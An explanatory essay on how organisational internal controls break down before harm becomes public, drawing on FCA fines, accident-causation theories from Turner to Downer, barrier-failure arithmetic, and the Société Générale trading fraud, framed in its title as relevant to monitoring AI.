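# How Internal Controls Fail Before Outside Harm Becomes Visible, and What This Means for Monitoring AI

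## What internal controls are and how they break down

Internal controls are the rules, checks, limits and alarms an organisation uses to prevent or detect its own errors and misconduct. Investigators of bank losses and industrial accidents often conclude that these controls had failed months or years before anyone outside noticed, with regulatory action, litigation and lost reputation following later. Gavin Hayes, head of policy at the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, a British professional body, said in the company directors' magazine Board Agenda in May 2026 that internal audit or compliance teams "often raised red flags years in advance", and that firms ignored the warnings or let the fixes stall.

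Hayes drew on the Chartered IIA's *Internal Control Failure!* (2026), a review of the 97 fines that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, issued from 2021 to 2025. The FCA directly cited failed or absent controls in 52 of them. It is still unclear whether the same order of events holds more generally. The answer matters to anyone who has to take an organisation's word that its checks still work, including people who now depend on AI companies to monitor their own systems.

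### Controls and the people who run them

A familiar control requires two signatures on any payment above a set sum. This makes it harder for one person to steal alone, and the second signatory may notice a wrong account number. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, applies the same idea in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which federal agencies must follow. GAO advises managers to practise segregation of duties, which means having different people authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the money.

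GAO defines internal control more broadly, as a process that an organisation's board, managers and staff carry out to give "reasonable assurance that the objectives of an entity will be achieved". Reasonable assurance is less than a guarantee, because outside events, human error and bad judgement can defeat a well-designed system. A loss therefore does not by itself prove that a control had broken down beforehand.

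Controls are either preventive or detective, depending on when they operate. The two-signature rule is preventive because it operates before the money leaves. A monthly comparison of the bank statement with the invoices is detective. It can find a bad payment only after the money has left, and it is useful only if someone then recovers the money or fixes the weakness that allowed the payment. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since they generally cost less for what they achieve. Where a preventive control is impossible, managers should make the detective ones stronger and faster.

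Organisations commonly divide the work among three groups, which internal auditors call the Three Lines Model. The first line does the work and owns its risks. In the payment example, this is the accounts team and the two signatories. The second line consists of departments such as compliance, risk and quality. The Chartered IIA describes them as monitoring how the first line manages risk and helping it to report problems. The third line is internal audit, which must be independent under the *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, which revised them in July 2026. An internal auditor might check fifty old payments to find out whether both signatories had really looked at them. In GAO's scheme, external auditors are outside the internal control system.

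Some firms do not maintain this division in practice. At Starling Bank, according to the Chartered IIA, no document set out the duties of the first and second lines. At Gatehouse Bank, the second line was doing work that belonged to the first, so it was checking its own work. At least 13 of the 52 firms in the review either had no internal audit function when the FCA fined them or have none today.

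### Four kinds of breakdown

A control breakdown can take four forms. A small charity's payments will do to illustrate them.

- The control is missing: the treasurer can pay any invoice alone.
- The control exists but does not work: the second trustee signs a whole book of blank cheques every January.
- The control works but nobody acts on its warnings: the bank's alerts about duplicate payments go to a mailbox that no one opens.
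- Those in charge override the control: the chair orders the clerk to release a payment on one signature.

The blank cheques are the hardest of these to spot from the records, because every cheque has two signatures. GAO would call this a deficiency in operation, meaning that people do not apply a sound control as designed, or that the person applying it lacks the authority or competence to do so. A deficiency in design means that the control is absent, or would not achieve its purpose even if everyone followed it. An inspector who reads only the rulebook can find design flaws but will miss the blank cheques.

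A missing control may do no damage for years. The psychologist James Reason used the term "latent condition" for a weakness that stays in a system until some local event exposes it. The control weaknesses behind a trading error at Citigroup's London securities business fit this description. According to the Chartered IIA, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly loaded a basket worth $444 billion. Several of the primary controls that should have stopped the order were absent or deficient. The firm failed to cancel some of the resulting $196 billion in erroneous orders, and $1.4 billion of sell orders went out across several European exchanges.

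One breakdown can also turn into another. In 2015 internal auditors at Guaranty Trust Bank's UK arm found that staff had wrongly marked about 8,000 customer records, so that the bank's daily screening skipped them. The first breakdown was a control that existed but did not work. The second came when the auditors recommended a correction and the bank did not take adequate steps. The FCA called the bank's conduct "reckless", a judgement that rests more on the second breakdown, because by then the bank's own auditors had told it about the problem.

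Estimates of how common each form is depend on who collects the data and which categories they use. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, and in more than half of them the investigators blamed a lack of controls or an override of existing ones. The accounting firm PBMares breaks down ACFE's data as 33% for a lack of controls, 19% for override and 18% for a lack of management review. None of these three categories covers warnings that nobody acted on, the most prominent form in the FCA cases.

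Collusion defeats the two-signature rule without anyone breaking it, because both signatories are taking part in the theft. ACFE found a median loss of $324,000 when a fraud involved three or more people, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone.

### The order of events

Testing whether controls fail first requires dates. Five of them matter, shown here for the invented charity.

| Event | What happens at the charity | Date |
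|---|---|---|
| Control fails | The second trustee starts signing blank cheques | January 2024 |
| First warning sign | The bookkeeper finds payments to a supplier nobody can trace | April 2024 |
| First outside harm | The charity runs short and misses hardship grants to tenants | June 2024 |
| Harm becomes publicly known | A local newspaper reports the missing money | March 2025 |
| External consequence | The regulator disqualifies the trustees | November 2025 |

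A warning sign is information that was available inside the organisation at the time, not something that only makes sense in hindsight. The lag is the time between any two of these dates, so its length depends heavily on which two are chosen. The bookkeeper's discovery came nineteen months before the regulator's decision but only two months before the tenants lost their grants, which left little time to prevent the harm. The public did not learn of the harm for another nine months. The sociologist Barry Turner used the term "incubation period" for the time in which such problems build up unnoticed or misread.

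Real cases rarely supply all five dates. Internal auditors at Nationwide, a British building society, raised concerns in 2016 that customers were using personal accounts for business and that no control monitored the practice. In 2020 they uncovered a fraud on the government's pandemic job-retention scheme, in which one personal account had received 26 substantial payments and the money had then gone abroad. The FCA fined Nationwide in 2025, about nine years after the first known warning. The known harm came only about four years after that warning, and earlier frauds may have exploited the same gap unnoticed. The remaining five years include the time the regulator took to investigate and decide. The Chartered IIA documents long intervals between audit findings and fines at several banks, but these intervals overstate the time that managers had to prevent harm.

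Harm can also come before the warning, as it often does with theft, which causes losses from the first day. In ACFE's cases, the typical fraud had run for 12 months before detection. Employers bore these losses, so they are not strictly outside harm, but they show how long harm can continue unnoticed. The figure covers only frauds that were eventually caught, and the duration of the others is unknown. Detected frauds do not always become public either. Victim organisations referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and some of the others said they feared bad publicity.

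Some breakdowns cause no harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last defence. For example, a clerk at the charity's bank might think a signature looks odd and telephone before releasing £90,000. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, describes near misses as potential incidents that have got through some barriers but not all. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observes that chance alone often decides whether a system failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome. Investigators can therefore learn as much about the state of the controls from a near miss as from an accident.

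### Leading and lagging indicators

HSE wrote its guide for chemical plants and other major hazards because too many organisations judged their controls by counting failures. HSE warns that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that senior managers are often surprised after a major incident because they sincerely believed the controls were working. Audits can miss this deterioration if they are too infrequent to catch rapid decay, and some auditors check that the right systems are in place without checking that they work.

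As a remedy, HSE proposes pairing two kinds of measure. A leading indicator, such as the share of last month's payments that two people actually examined, measures the state of the controls before harm occurs. A lagging indicator counts harm that has occurred, such as money lost, injuries or fines.

People draw the line between leading and lagging indicators in different places. Hopkins shows this with the alarms on a hazardous plant. Managers can count how many alarm tests staff carry out on schedule, how many alarms fail when tested, and how many fail when needed. Under HSE's formal definition, an alarm that fails a test is a leading indicator, but one of HSE's examples lists it as lagging. HSE also classes near misses as lagging, while the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, gives them a separate tier in *Process Safety Metrics*. Drawing the line at harm settles most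 of these disagreements, because all three alarm counts and a count of near misses are then leading as long as nobody has been hurt and nothing has been lost.

Hopkins thinks the labels matter little. In his view, a useful measure reflects how well the controls work and counts events that happen often enough for managers to speak of a rate. Managers learn almost nothing about a plant's explosion risk from ten years without an explosion. Injury counts can also mislead, because most injuries come from falls, trips and vehicles. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, the plant had an impeccable injury record but was managing its major hazards poorly.

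Managers can improve measures of activity in good conscience while safety gets worse. If a bonus depends on the number of people trained, managers can raise that number by shortening the course. A plant may also test every alarm on time and find that many fail, but a manager who checks only whether the tests were on schedule will see a perfect score. Hopkins therefore prefers to count failures in use wherever they are frequent enough, and to rely on tests and schedules only where failures are too rare.

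### A weak claim and a strong one

The statement that controls fail first can mean two things. The weak claim is that control breakdowns came before many disasters. The strong claim is that an organisation whose controls have broken down is more likely to suffer a disaster than one whose controls are sound.

A good deal of evidence for the weak claim comes from investigators who start from disasters and look back. Hopkins, citing Turner's research, writes that virtually every major accident had warning signs and would not have happened if the organisation had responded to them. But looking back cannot establish the strong claim. To see why, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 firms suffer a disaster, and that investigators find an earlier control breakdown in 9 of the 10.

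| | If 900 of the 1,000 firms had a breakdown | If 300 of the 1,000 firms had a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters with an earlier breakdown | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Disaster rate among firms with a breakdown | 1% (9 of 900) | 3% (9 of 300) |
| Disaster rate among firms without one | 1% (1 of 100) | 0.14% (1 of 700) |

The investigators' finding is the same in both columns. In the first, a breakdown doesn't help predict which firm will have a disaster, because nearly every firm has a breakdown. In the second, a firm with a breakdown is 21 times as likely to have a disaster as a firm without one. Still, 291 of the 300 firms with a breakdown avoid disaster, so a manager who ignores the warning will usually avoid it too.

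The FCA fines support only the weak claim, and they are not especially strong evidence even for that. The Chartered IIA looked only at firms that the regulator had fined, so it left out firms with equally poor controls and no fine. The evidence is also partly circular, because the FCA can punish inadequate controls in themselves. In many of the money-laundering cases, it warned of what criminals could have done because of the poor controls, without showing that any had done it. The breakdown in those cases was the offence itself, so it had to come before the fine.

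ACFE's finding that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag has a similar limit. Investigators recorded the flags after they knew who the fraudster was, and nobody counted the honest colleagues who behaved the same way. ACFE's comparison of victims that had a given control with victims that lacked it comes closer to supporting the strong claim. For instance, PBMares reports that management review was associated with 55% lower median losses. But every organisation in that comparison had suffered a fraud, so the figure is evidence about how large frauds grow, not how likely they are to happen.

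To test the strong claim, researchers need to compare organisations whose control breakdowns came to light before anyone knew the outcome with similar organisations whose controls were sound. They also need to know what later happened to both groups, including the weak firms that came to no harm and the sound ones that failed without warning. Such data are scarce, since few organisations voluntarily publish their own control failures. Financial reporting in the United States is a partial exception, because listed companies there must disclose any material weakness, a control flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the accounts will go undetected.

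## Why failing controls go unnoticed: theories of accidents

Comparing weak organisations with sound ones would show whether control breakdowns lead to disaster, but not how people can work with a broken control for years without noticing or repairing it. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have proposed several explanations, mostly drawn from accidents in industry and transport. These researchers disagree about how many accidents give any warning that people could have used.

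### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner began with public inquiries. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, classified the evidence from inquiries into three major disasters and looked for what they had in common. His book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the six stages through which he thought a disaster develops:

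1. People share beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions that match those beliefs.
2. In the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs build up.
3. A precipitating event exposes the hidden problems and a gap in defences that had seemed secure.
4. The disaster begins and does its direct harm.
5. Rescuers and managers improvise, and start to revise their understanding of what they were dealing with.
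6. After an inquiry, people settle on new beliefs and new precautions.

In the invented charity, the trustees all believe that two signatures protect the money. Payments to a supplier nobody can trace contradict that belief, but a bookkeeper who trusts the signatures may assume there was a filing error.

Turner gave several reasons why people miss such events. They hold fixed beliefs, concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. In complicated situations they struggle to identify the important information, and strangers such as visitors or trespassers add to the confusion. Staff also break safety rules without anyone noticing, sometimes because the rules are out of date or nobody knows them. And people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a growing danger.

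He also thought that a large disaster needs an organisation to produce it, because one person rarely has the time or resources to do so much damage. When a mistake enters near the top of a hierarchy, everyone below carries it out in an orderly way. Something similar happened at Guaranty Trust Bank's UK arm, where the daily screening skipped the same wrongly marked customers every time.

Turner defines the incubation period more narrowly than people often do. It covers only events that people fail to perceive or perceive wrongly. He would tend to class an incident caused solely by a poor response to a recognised warning as an ordinary accident. Many of the FCA cases are therefore borderline under his theory, because internal auditors had recognised the problem and reported it.

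### Reason's latent conditions

James Reason (1990) turned attention away from the people operating a system. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, he distinguished active failures from latent failures, which he later called latent conditions. An active failure has an immediate bad effect, as when a train driver passes a red signal. Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to create latent failures, because they work far from the place and time of the accident.

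Reason pictured an organisation as a row of layers, from first to last: senior decisions, line management, the conditions in which people work, the work itself, and the defences. Most unsafe acts cause no damage because some layer stops them. Harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers happen to line up with a local trigger. He compared the dormant weaknesses to pathogens that live in the body and cause disease only in combination with stress or some other outside factor. Nobody can foresee every trigger, but an inspector with enough access and knowledge can look for the weaknesses beforehand.

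Managers let these weaknesses accumulate partly because they get clearer feedback on production than on safety. They quickly see fairly certain results from money spent on production, while the best result of safety spending is that an accident does not happen. When managers do get bad news, they may blame careless operators or reassure themselves by listing all the safety devices they have installed.

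Reason borrowed a classification from the sociologist Ron Westrum to describe how organisations respond to warnings. Some deny the problem by punishing the person who reported it or disputing the report. Others repair it locally, for instance by disciplining a clerk who released a bad payment. The best ask why the clerk was able to release it, and reform the system. Local repair is easy to mistake for a solution because it does remove the particular fault.

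Reason used figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52% as human performance problems and 33% as design deficiencies. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That matches the share due to failure to follow procedures, which was 16% of the 52%, so he appears to have counted an operator's lack of knowledge or training as the organisation's failure. This is reasonable, but a different choice would change the percentage. The reports also cover only times when something went wrong, so, like the FCA fines, they cannot support the strong claim.

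### What a clean record is worth

Because defences are layered, a broken control can go unnoticed for years. A plant might face ten dangerous events a year, such as pressure surges, with three barriers between each event and harm. If each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail in one event out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so harm occurs about once in 100 years.

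Now suppose that one barrier fails every time. With only two barriers still working, harm follows one event in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). Harm becomes ten times as frequent, occurring every 10 years on average.

Its managers will struggle to see this from the accident record. In five years the plant meets 50 dangerous events. The chance that none of them causes harm is 0.95 with all three barriers working (0.999 to the power of 50) and 0.61 with one barrier dead (0.99 to the power of 50). Five years without harm are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with all three barriers working as with one dead. A manager who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a barrier was dead should still put the chance at 39% after those five years. It would take about 33 years without harm for the record to be 20 times as likely with all three barriers working.

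A direct test reveals a dead barrier much faster. A dead barrier fails every test, while a working one fails one in ten, so one failure is 10 times as likely if the barrier is dead, and two failures are 100 times as likely. One success proves that the barrier is not dead, provided the test resembles real use.

Counting near misses also helps, but how much depends on which barrier has stopped working. Suppose events meet the barriers in order. If the first barrier has stopped working, the second faces ten events a year instead of one, and staff could notice the change within months. But an event reaches the last barrier only about once in ten years. If that barrier has stopped working, the first event to reach it causes harm, with no unusual run of near misses beforehand. Hopkins would rely on tests in this situation.

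### When barriers share a cause of failure

The calculation changes if the barriers can fail for the same reason. Suppose a power cut disables all three in one event out of 100, and each barrier still fails one time in ten, including power cuts. The chance that all three fail is now 1% from the power cut plus about 0.07% from coincidence. Harm occurs about once in nine years, even though no barrier is permanently out of action. If the barriers always fail together, three of them protect the plant no better than one.

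| State of the three barriers | Chance that an event causes harm | Average time between harms | Chance of five harm-free years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work, failures independent | 0.1% | 100 years | 0.95 |
| One dead, the others independent | 1% | 10 years | 0.61 |
| All work, but a shared cause disables them in 1 event out of 100 | 1.07% | 9 years | 0.58 |
| All work, but they always fail together | 10% | 1 year | 0.005 |

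Testing the barriers one at a time will not reveal the shared cause, because each one passes nine tests in ten, as expected. If all three were tested together, they would all fail only about once in 93 attempts, so it is usually more practical to look for what they have in common, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or a manager. For example, two signatories who both defer to the same chair are more like one barrier than two.

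In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, where the failure of one booster seal led to the failure of its backup. They add that having a backup had made the decision makers overconfident. A second barrier can thus encourage people to take risks they would have avoided with only one.

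### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Pressure to save money can be a shared cause of failures across a whole organisation. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, examined court reports on the disasters at the Bhopal and Flixborough chemical plants, on the ferry at Zeebrugge and at the Chernobyl reactor. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he concluded that the organisations had moved systematically towards disaster while trying to cut costs in a competitive environment, and that the disasters were not caused by coincidences of independent failures.

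Rasmussen's model starts from the freedom people have in how they do their jobs. Three boundaries limit that freedom. Beyond the first the firm goes out of business, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers push people away from financial failure, and people look for ways of working that take less effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. Daily variations in how people do a task, which Rasmussen likened to the random motion of gas molecules, give them many chances to find a cheaper or easier method.

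Managers see the accounts and workers feel the workload, but the safety boundary is harder to see because breaking one of several defences has no immediate effect. Where the boundary lies for one person also depends on which defences others have already weakened. Rasmussen shows this with the Zeebrugge ferry, which capsized after leaving port with its bow doors open. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable. Each decision could look sensible to the person making it, but none of these people could easily see how the decisions combined.

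If Rasmussen is right, removing the immediate trigger of an accident achieves little, because another trigger would probably cause the same accident later. Widening the safety margin may not help for long, since people adapt and use up the extra margin. A safety campaign works only while someone keeps countering the pressure to economize. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and give people the chance to learn how to cope near it.

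The court reports cover only organisations that ended in disaster, so they cannot support the strong claim either. Drift plausibly explains how these organisations' defences decayed, but we cannot use it to estimate the rate at which defences decay in general.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen's workers cannot see how close they are to the boundary, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who saw damage, measured it and wrote it down. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she took up the Challenger case as an example of misconduct because a presidential commission had reported that NASA managers broke the agency's rules. She closely examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed the rules. She then reconstructed years of decisions about the shuttle's boosters, using sources including more than 122,000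 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and interviews of her own.

She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept, step by step, departures from what they originally expected. NASA's engineers did not expect hot gas to damage the booster seals. When it did, they analysed the damage, applied a fix or judged the risk acceptable, and flew again. Every safe return strengthened their belief that the problem was under control. As the clean-record calculation shows, a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety when harm is rare even in the weakened system.

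Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the warnings did not look like warnings at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Still others became routine, and repeated damage began to look like a sign that the machine was working as predicted. The engineers had classified this danger as tolerable, but they were not indifferent to danger in general. NASA grounded the shuttle for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

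Pressure to keep to the launch schedule favoured that classification, and so did the way NASA organised its checks. Before each flight, four levels of review examined the engineering risks. But the higher levels depended on the project groups for their information and analysis, so they mostly passed the original judgement upwards. In terms of the barrier calculation, the four reviews shared a cause of failure. NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody was concealing it.

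Much of Vaughan's evidence comes from documents that people wrote before the accident, so hindsight is less likely to have influenced it than Turner's or Rasmussen's. But she chose NASA because of a disaster, and people in other organisations may accept anomalies just as gradually and turn out to be right. An investigation found much the same pattern after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, but Vaughan worked on that investigation's staff, so its support is only partly independent.

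If Vaughan is right, it is also harder to judge a control from its paperwork. An inspector at NASA would have found complete records, regular reviews and staff who obeyed the rules. It would have been more useful to check whether the amount of damage that engineers accepted had grown over the years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) adds that the engineers had no readings from the seals in flight and could only examine them afterwards, so all new evidence came from shuttles that had survived.

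### Perrow's case that some accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, doubted that good management could prevent every disaster. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that systems are prone to what he called normal accidents when they are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one process triggers the next so quickly and rigidly that people have little time to intervene.

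*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells Perrow's account of the Three Mile Island accident. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water. The backup valves were closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown the operators this. A relief valve then failed, but its indicator light showed that it had worked. Each fault was ordinary, but in a plant with millions of interacting parts, some very unlikely combination of faults is almost bound to occur eventually. Before the accident, nothing distinguishes the faults that will combine to cause it from the many others that cause no accident.

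Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, and he thought normal accidents were a minority. He did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl among them, and he attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and social causes. But where his theory applies, it weakens the case for looking for warning signs. It also implies that extra safety devices can do harm as well as good, because each one adds possible interactions.

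Leveson and her co-authors agree that complexity makes accidents more likely, but object to how Perrow applies the idea. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated accidentally. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has long been dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous systems that he ranked low. This example is weaker, because the version of the chart in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?* (Shaba, 2015) puts chemical plants in the high-risk corner. Shaba, a safety engineer, disputes that placement because the plants have buffers, which make them less tightly coupled than they look. It is hard to predict anything from a chart whose readers disagree this much.

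Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the theory cannot be disproved, because any safe system would be classed as simple or loosely coupled. Leveson and colleagues propose measuring actual designs instead of labelling whole industries. Engineers can often choose a more loosely coupled design. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake.

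Their example of an accident without a broken part is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because of how two working components interacted. Unfolding the landing legs produced a brief, expected signal. The software treated it as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut the engines down too early. Testing each component against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The missing control was a check on how the two behaved together, which GAO would class as a deficiency in design.

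### Organisations with few accidents

A group centred at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious failures. Todd La Porte and his colleagues observed the US air traffic control system, an electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They found people who paid close attention to small problems and handed decisions to whoever had the most relevant skill. When an air traffic controller had too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gathered silently behind the screen and pointed out danger spots. On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing.

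These researchers see safety as something people can organise, and a 1989 World Bank workshop even described such organisations as operating safely even when close to the boundary. This view is more hopeful than Rasmussen's, in which people near the boundary are likely to cross it.

Leveson and colleagues reply that the researchers chose their cases for their good records. Nobody can tell from these cases alone whether the practices produced the safety, because organisations with poor records may have had the same practices. The conditions were also favourable, because the technology was stable and well understood, and the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A sailor can stop a landing on a carrier without knowing about the wider situation, because stopping is almost always safe at sea, whereas a pilot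 who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards another aircraft.

A good safety record is also stronger evidence when the organisation faces danger more often. Five years without an accident is weak evidence if there are only ten dangerous events a year. Air traffic controllers handle so many flights that a long safe record is strong evidence that their system works, whatever the reason. Near misses are more ambiguous. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many involving nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take them as evidence of luck or of robust defences. Knowing which barriers failed in each case and how many were left would help to decide between the two.

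### Downer's epistemic accidents

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks Perrow identified only one kind of unavoidable accident. Downer describes another, the epistemic accident, which happens because a technical assumption turns out to be false even though people had good reason to believe it. Engineers cannot reproduce the whole world in a laboratory, so they decide which conditions matter and test those. If their theory leaves out something important, their tests will probably leave it out too, and the results will seem to confirm the theory.

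A normal accident depends on an unlikely combination of events, so it is unlikely to happen twice in the same form. An epistemic accident comes from a false assumption that affects every machine built on it, so it will probably recur until someone finds the cause. Engineers can therefore learn a great deal from the first one about preventing others. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative systems, where people have the least experience to correct their theories.

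Downer's main example is the fuselage that tore open on Aloha Airlines flight 243 in 1988, though US investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance. The disagreement is partly about what "could not have been foreseen" means. Downer accepts that ideal tests, on hundreds of aircraft over several decades, might have revealed the problem, but no manufacturer could have run them. The accidents he describes are therefore unavoidable for people with limited time and money. This still seriously limits monitoring, because a control can pass every reasonable test and protect against the wrong danger.

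Hopkins has criticised Perrow's theory for its narrow scope and for offering little help with prevention. Downer replies that a theory may be useful because it identifies accidents that preventive measures will not stop. The remaining choices in those cases are to limit the possible damage, innovate more slowly, or not build the system.

### Can the theories explain any accident afterwards?

Perrow also objected that investigators examine systems that failed, "not the ones with the same characteristics that have not failed". With enough searching, they could probably find an outdated rule, a dismissed complaint and a recent budget cut in almost any organisation. According to Rasmussen, workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can disrupt an office by doing so. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident. The incubation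 period also has no fixed starting point, so investigators can search as far back as they need to.

This objection is serious for Turner's stages, which describe how past disasters developed but give no threshold at which an inspector should worry. Reason saw the same danger in his own theory, writing that its comparison of latent failures to pathogens would fail if people could identify those failures only in retrospect. To avoid that, researchers would have to find general indicators of an organisation's condition and show that they are associated with accidents across many kinds of system. He cites one comparison of safe and unsafe companies, matched on other characteristics, in which senior managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups and a good safety information system came second. This is closer to the evidence the strong claim needs, but the association does not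 show whether the information system came before the good safety record.

Perrow's and Downer's theories have a similar problem. After a surprising accident, a defender can always say that the combination of failures was too unlikely to foresee or that the assumption had seemed reasonable, and an opponent can always describe a test that would have caught it. The dispute would be easier to settle if each side said in advance what an inspector would find. Reason's theory implies that the inspector would find barriers that fail when tested. Vaughan's implies a dated series of decisions, each accepting a little more damage than the one before. If Perrow or Downer is right about a particular system, the inspector would find nothing that distinguishes it from similar systems that stay safe.

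## Bank failures reconstructed by investigators

Banks keep trading records, emails and recorded telephone calls, so investigators can sometimes date a control breakdown to the day. They did so after Société Générale lost billions of euros on one trader's bets in 2008, and after JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars in the "London Whale" affair of 2012. At Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts without customers' permission, investigators could often date the trouble only to a quarter or a year. We can learn from these cases who knew of a problem and how long they had to act on it, but not how often similar breakdowns do no harm, because all three ended in scandal.

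The losses at Société Générale and JPMorgan hurt the banks and therefore their shareholders, who count as outsiders here because they had no part in running the banks. The failures at Wells Fargo harmed customers.

### Société Générale: how one trader hid his bets

Jérôme Kerviel worked on a Paris desk that dealt in turbo warrants, securities that let clients bet on a share or index and expire if the price crosses a set barrier. His job was to hedge the bank's risk from its clients' bets by holding offsetting positions. According to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, he also placed huge bets of his own on whether prices would rise or fall.

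To hide a bet, Kerviel entered a fictitious trade in the opposite direction. If he had really bought €1 billion of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date), a fictitious sale of €1 billion made his net position look like zero. The bank would have exposed the fake as soon as it asked the other party to confirm the trade. But banks normally confirm trades with a distant start date only a few days before that date, so he chose distant dates, cancelled the trades in time and entered new ones. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades of this kind and another 115 that he had used to hide profits and losses. In one case he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares at €63 and selling them at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million.

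The first known warning came in July 2005, when Kerviel's manager discovered that Kerviel had held an unhedged position of about €10 million in the insurer Allianz overnight. The manager reprimanded him informally but missed the fictitious trades that went with the position. He also tolerated bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, although these had nothing to do with hedging warrants. By August 2006 the hidden positions had reached about €140 million.

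This manager resigned in January 2007, and from 12 January to 1 April nobody directly supervised the desk. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly earnings, and in March Kerviel signed off the earnings of his own main portfolio. His hidden bet against the German share index, the DAX, grew from about €850 million on 24 January to €5.6 billion by the end of March.

A new manager arrived in April with no experience of trading. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its €125 million limit, but Kerviel's fictitious trades nearly always kept it there. He did not regularly look at the list of the day's trades or use the software for explaining profits and losses, and the inspectors believe that either would have exposed the fraud. Kerviel's position passed €30 billion in July. He closed it, built another of about the same size by the end of October, and closed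 that too.

Between 2 and 18 January 2008, Kerviel bet €49 billion on rising prices. Société Générale discovered the position over the weekend of 19 and 20 January and sold it over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. Kerviel had secretly made €1.5 billion in 2007, which reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion. The bank announced the loss on 24 January. The French banking regulator's inspectors started work the next day, and magistrates opened criminal proceedings on 28 January, according to the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008).

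The size of the loss depended heavily on when the bank found out. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that Kerviel's hidden result fell to a loss of more than €2.5 billion during 2007 before it recovered. At the end of December he held no index positions and the bank was €1.5 billion better off. The controls were no better in December than in January, so the whole of 2007 was in effect a near miss.

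### Counting the alerts

The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* reported that Société Générale had ignored 75 warnings dating from June 2006 to the beginning of 2008, while Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* put the number at 93. Both attributed their figure to the bank's interim report of February 2008. The alerts listed in that report's table add up to 75. No total of 93 appears in the table or the final report, and Risk.net does not explain what it counted, so 75 is the better figure to use.

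By May the inspectors had revised the list to 74 alerts. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, but could not connect the other 10. They counted each email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades as an alert, so some alerts concern the same anomaly, such as an accounting discrepancy in April 2007 that staff followed up in further emails. The inspectors searched only for alerts about Kerviel, so nobody knows how many alerts about honest traders the same teams were handling.

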